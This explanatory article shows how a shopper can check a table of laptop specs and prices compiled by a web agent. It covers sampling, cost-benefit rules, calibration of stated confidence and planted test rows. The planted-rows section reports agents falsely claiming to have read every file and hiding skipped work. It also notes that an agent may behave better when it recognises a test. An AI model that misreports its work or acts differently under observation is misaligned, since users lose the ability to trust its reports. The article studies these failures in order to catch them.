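At a 5% error rate, the number of cells to check hardly grows with the size of the table. Random sampling is therefore inefficient for one table of 100 cells, where it means checking nearly half of them, but efficient for judging an agent over dozens of tables. For the same reason, a rule such as "check 2% of the cells" is much less likely to catch errors in a small table than in a large one. When 10% of items are bad, a 2% sample finds at least one of them 19% of the time in a set of 100 and 88% of the time in a set of 1,000.

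These numbers assume that the checker recognises every wrong cell they look at. If they catch only 80%, the 59 checks become 74.

### When a sample contains no errors

If the shopper checks 30 cells and finds no errors, the error rate could still be nearly 10%. At a rate of 9.5%, 30 checks would find no errors 5% of the time (0.905³⁰ ≈ 0.05), so a clean sample can't rule out that rate at the usual 95% level. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) gives surgeons a simple version of this calculation: after n operations without a particular complication, the upper limit for its rate is about 3/n. By that rule, it takes 300 clean checks to bring the limit down to 1%. In a table of exactly 100 cells, there could still be eight errors among the other 70 after 30 clean checks.

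An upper limit is higher than the best estimate. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (2002) warns that using upper limits in later decisions out of caution can backfire. The shopper might spend hours checking trivial cells as if a tenth of them were wrong. One common estimate adds one imaginary error and one imaginary correct cell to the sample, which gives 1/32, or about 3%. Another adds half of each and gives 1.6%. With so few checks, the choice of formula matters, and the agent's record on earlier tables is a better guide than either estimate.

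Under the IPPC standard, it is not acceptable to resample after a bad result in the hope of a better one. A shopper who finds three errors in 30 cells and then none in another 30 has found three errors in 60 cells.

### Errors that cluster by site

Suppose the 20 laptops come from ten shops, two from each, so each shop accounts for ten cells. One shop blocked the agent, which filled all ten cells with wrong values. The shopper has time for ten checks:

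| How the shopper picks ten cells | Chance of finding the problem |
|---|---|
| All ten from one random shop | 10% |
| Ten at random from the whole table | 67% |
| One at random from each shop | 100% |

Taking some cells from every group is called stratified sampling. According to the IPPC standard, it almost always improves detection, and clustering makes faults harder to find. A comment on the draft standard objected that the usual sample sizes still hold if inspectors draw every item at random. That is correct for a fixed number of wrong cells, because the formula for a small table depends on how many cells are wrong, not where they are. But people tend to check in batches. Once a product page is open, it is easy to check all five cells from it, and if one mistake affected the whole page, the last four checks add little.

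Checking one random cell from each shop is certain to find a problem only if the problem affects every cell from that shop. If a shop showed prices for the wrong country, two of its ten cells would be wrong, and a random check would catch this only 20% of the time. Checking one price from each shop would be better, although the result would no longer estimate the error rate of the whole table.

The cell should also have a distinctive value. *Beyond Isolated Dots* (2025), which tests how well models build tables from documents, describes a medical table in which Claude Opus 4.6 recovered every row and column but assigned several values to the wrong patients. Some cells for sex and treatment were still right because the patients happened to have the same values. On a laptop page, "in stock" or "30 days" could also match by chance, while the weight or part number probably wouldn't. If a cell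 is wrong, the next ones to check are the rest of its row and that shop's other cells in the same column.

### When a check is worth its cost

For the values behind a decision, the question is whether a check saves more than it costs. If p is the chance that a value is wrong, L the loss if the shopper relies on it, and c the cost of checking, the shopper should check when:

p × L > c

Suppose there is a 3% chance that the agent has confused two versions of a laptop, and that buying the wrong one would cost the shopper $400. The expected loss is 0.03 × $400 = $12. If a check takes two minutes and the shopper values their time at $30 an hour, the check costs $1 and is worthwhile. It stays worthwhile as long as the chance of an error is above 0.25%.

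This assumes that the check always finds the error and prevents the loss. A check that catches 80% of errors saves $9.60 on average. If the shop offers free returns, L may be only the trouble of sending the laptop back. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) similarly proposes ranking AI answers for review by how likely they are to be wrong, whether a reviewer can do anything about it, how much is at stake and what the review costs. When only 20% of the answers could be reviewed, this ranking and one based on risk alone nearly tied on one measure of exposure to wrong answers. The fuller ranking did better on a second measure, but that result depends on assumptions about which kinds of error a reviewer can fix.

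A shopper can also lose out by rejecting a good laptop because of an agent's error. If the agent reports €1,249 for a laptop that costs €1,049, the shopper may never look at it again. Values that narrowly ruled out a good laptop are therefore worth checking, but there is no need to check the battery life of one that is far too heavy. Opening a page takes up most of the time in a check, so once it is open the shopper might as well check the price, stock and return window together.

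### Asking the agent how sure it is

The hardest number to find is p. Asking the agent for its confidence in each value takes almost no effort, but the answers are usually too high. In *BrowseConf*, Ou, Li and colleagues (2025) had two web agents answer questions from BrowseComp, a benchmark of facts that are hard to find online, and rate their confidence from 0 to 100. When the agents reported 90 to 94, they were right at most 53% of the time.

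The ratings still helped separate right answers from wrong ones. Almost no answers rated below 70 were right, while those rated above 95 were right more than twice as often as answers overall. The agents were also instructed never to answer that they couldn't find something, which probably led to many weak guesses.

Rerunning only the uncertain questions was efficient. When the agent based on gpt-oss-120b started again after each low confidence rating, up to ten times, its accuracy rose from 33.8% to 52.1% with an average of 3.8 attempts per question. A majority vote over ten attempts reached 47.5%.

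Newer models are still overconfident. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, tested six models on questions about a folder of invented financial documents, many of them irrelevant. Of the 167 wrong answers that came with a confidence rating, 72% were rated 80 or higher. A provisional regrading, which accepted more answers as correct, lowered this to about half. If errors in the shopper's table followed the same pattern, checking only the cells rated below 80 would miss two to four of the five wrong ones.

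Some models' ratings of their own answers were more informative than others. GPT-5.6 Sol rated 118 of its 123 answers at 90 or more, and 81% of those were right, so its ratings hardly separated right answers from wrong ones. Fable 5 was right in 89% of the answers it rated at 90 or more and in only one of the six it rated below 60.

Web access can make confidence ratings worse. *Look It Up* (2025) measured the typical gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy. With web search, the gap grew from 10 to 17 percentage points for GPT-5 and from 8 to 21 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, although overall accuracy improved.

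How overconfident a model is seems to depend on the kind of tool it uses. In *The Confidence Dichotomy*, Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) measured a model's average confidence in its wrong answers, with and without tools. On one set of factual questions, it was 88% without search and 95% after training with search. On one set of maths problems, it fell from 97% to 87% after training with a tool that runs code. They suggest that noisy search results encourage false certainty, while code gives clear feedback when something fails. This was a pilot study on a model with only 3 billion parameters.

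Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, studied four models on long runs of up to 50 steps. The agents' stated confidence did not consistently predict success better than the step number alone, and averages over whole runs hid overconfidence that appeared only in the later steps.

So a low rating is a good reason to check a cell, but a high rating doesn't justify skipping the check. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion, that such ratings can rank an agent's actions but can't serve as probabilities until someone has adjusted them against known results. A shopper therefore shouldn't use a rating of "97% sure" to set p at 3%.

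### Better signs of a wrong cell

Seeing whether a model's answer changes when its input changes is a better test of the answer than asking the model how sure it is. Researchers often score such tests by AUROC, the chance that a random correct answer gets a higher confidence score than a random wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. For questions about tables, *Calibrated Confidence Estimation for Tabular Question Answering* (2026) reports AUROCs of 0.42 to 0.76 when models rated their own answers and 0.78 to 0.86 for methods that varied the input or output. One of these methods shows the model the same table in several formats and counts how often the answers agree.

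*Typed Decision Models on Tabular Data* (2026) found that a language model's stated confidence was the least informative predictor of which of its decisions would change when the table was rewritten. But checking whether decisions change will not catch a model that misreads a heading the same way in every format.

In *Beyond Logprobs*, Kumar (2026) combined several signals into a score for finding errors in values that GPT-4o had taken from invoices. One reading requested each value by name, which makes the model more likely to invent missing ones. Another listed whatever values it found in the document, which makes it more likely to overlook some. The score also used the scanned text's quality and position on the page. It reached an AUROC of 0.93, compared with 0.69 for stated confidence. In the highest score band, 99.1% of the values were right, compared with about 73% overall. The main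 test had only 267 values, and the score was first trained on about a thousand others with known answers, which a shopper wouldn't have.

A useful trustworthiness score has to apply to a single field. *Real-Time Trustworthiness Scoring for LLM Structured Outputs and Data Extraction* (Goh and Mueller, 2026) describes a test in which GPT-5 extracted 97.9% of fields correctly but got every field right in only 46% of documents. A warning about the whole document would leave a person searching dozens of fields for the mistake. Calling a model judge separately for each field was better at finding errors than one call for all of them, but it cost more. Goh and Mueller work at Cleanlab, the company behind a third method, which combines five calls and did better than both.

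### Why not to recheck everything with a model

A second reading can also replace correct values with wrong ones. *Who Should Verify?* (2026) describes two models that each answered 803 of 1,000 multiple-choice questions correctly on their own. Both then reviewed a third model's answers, of which 786 were right:

| Reviewer | Errors corrected | Right answers broken | Right at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
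| GPT-5.4-mini | 93 | 66 | 813 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98 | 122 | 762 |

Haiku fixed slightly more errors but left the answers worse than before. Its own score on the questions gave no hint of this.

Checking fewer answers can reduce the errors that checking introduces. In *Think Again or Think Longer?* (2026), a system that checked only the 3% of school maths problems it selected was 1.06 percentage points more accurate than one that checked them all, and it changed no correct answers to wrong ones. On harder problems, it checked about half and was 0.8 points more accurate than checking everything. However, giving the model more room for its first attempt worked about as well on those harder problems and used 28% fewer tokens.

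For the shopper's table, a second reading should therefore cover only flagged cells.

### Planting rows with known answers

The shopper can also test the agent by adding a few laptops whose details they have already looked up. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, used a similar method on agents that review files. They planted one to four defects in each of five sets of files, such as the code of a billing service. Before the test, they confirmed that a model could find each defect when given only the relevant files, and that it no longer reported the defect once they removed it.

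The agents reported 83.2% of the planted defects when they had read all the evidence and 1.8% when they had not. Agents that falsely claimed to have read every file missed 58% of the defects, compared with 32% for agents that had opened every file. The planted defects therefore revealed skipped work that the agents did not disclose in their final reports. The tasks were deliberately demanding, so these rates don't apply to a simple shopping table.

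For the laptop table, three planted rows could test different faults:

- a laptop with several memory sizes, to test for misread tables
- a laptop with no published battery life, to test for invented values
- a model number that doesn't exist, which the agent should report as not found

The shopper should look up the answers on the same day, since prices change, and shouldn't tell the agent which rows are planted. If the agent gets one wrong, it is worth finding the cause before checking anything else, because the same fault may affect other rows.

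Passing the test proves much less. An agent with an independent one-in-five chance of mishandling each laptop still gets all three planted rows right 51% of the time (0.8³). The rows test only the faults and shops the shopper thought of, so a planted laptop from one shop can't reveal that another shop blocked the agent. The share of planted rows the agent gets wrong also doesn't estimate the table's error rate, because the shopper chose those rows for their difficulty. An agent may also work more carefully if it recognises a test, and a nonexistent model number could reveal that it is being tested.

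### The laptop table from start to finish

It makes sense to run cheap checks on every cell and save expensive ones for the few that matter. *Online Verification of Language Model Responses Under Cost Constraints* (2026) studies an automated version, which chooses between cheap checkers for each answer and can pass difficult cases to an expensive one. A shopper can follow a fixed order:

1. Ordinary code runs the reload-and-match procedure on all 100 cells and flags any it can't confirm.
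2. Another model reads the flagged cells again from screenshots, without seeing the agent's answers. The shopper looks up the cells where the two readings differ.
3. Just before buying, the shopper puts each of the three leading laptops in the basket and confirms its version, price and stock.

The next table shows how long this might take. All the times and cell counts are assumptions, including the counts of 12 flagged cells and four that the shopper has to look up from among them.

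| Step | Cells | Computer's time | Shopper's time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code checks | 100 | 7 minutes | 1 minute |
| Second reading | 12 | 2 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Basket check | 6 | None | 6 minutes |
| Total | | 9 minutes | 9 minutes |

At 30 seconds per cell, checking all 100 by hand would take 50 minutes. The saving depends mostly on the number of flagged cells. If several shops block the program and it flags 60, the second step could take longer than all the others.

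The basket check comes last because prices can change. It is worth doing even if the earlier steps found no problem. Suppose those steps lowered the chance of a $400 mistake about a leading laptop from 3% to 1%. The expected loss is still $4, and the check costs $1. A mistake about battery life with the same 1% chance would cost only $50, so the expected loss is 50 cents and a separate check isn't worth it.

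All these steps can miss an error that pushed a good laptop out of the top three. Looking up the values that ruled out the two closest runners-up would take at most two more minutes.

If one basket price differs from the table, the shopper can correct it and compare the laptops again. If two of the three differ, the errors probably share a cause, such as missing VAT or an old cached copy, because this would happen less than 1% of the time if 5% of prices were wrong independently. The shopper should then check the whole price column before buying.
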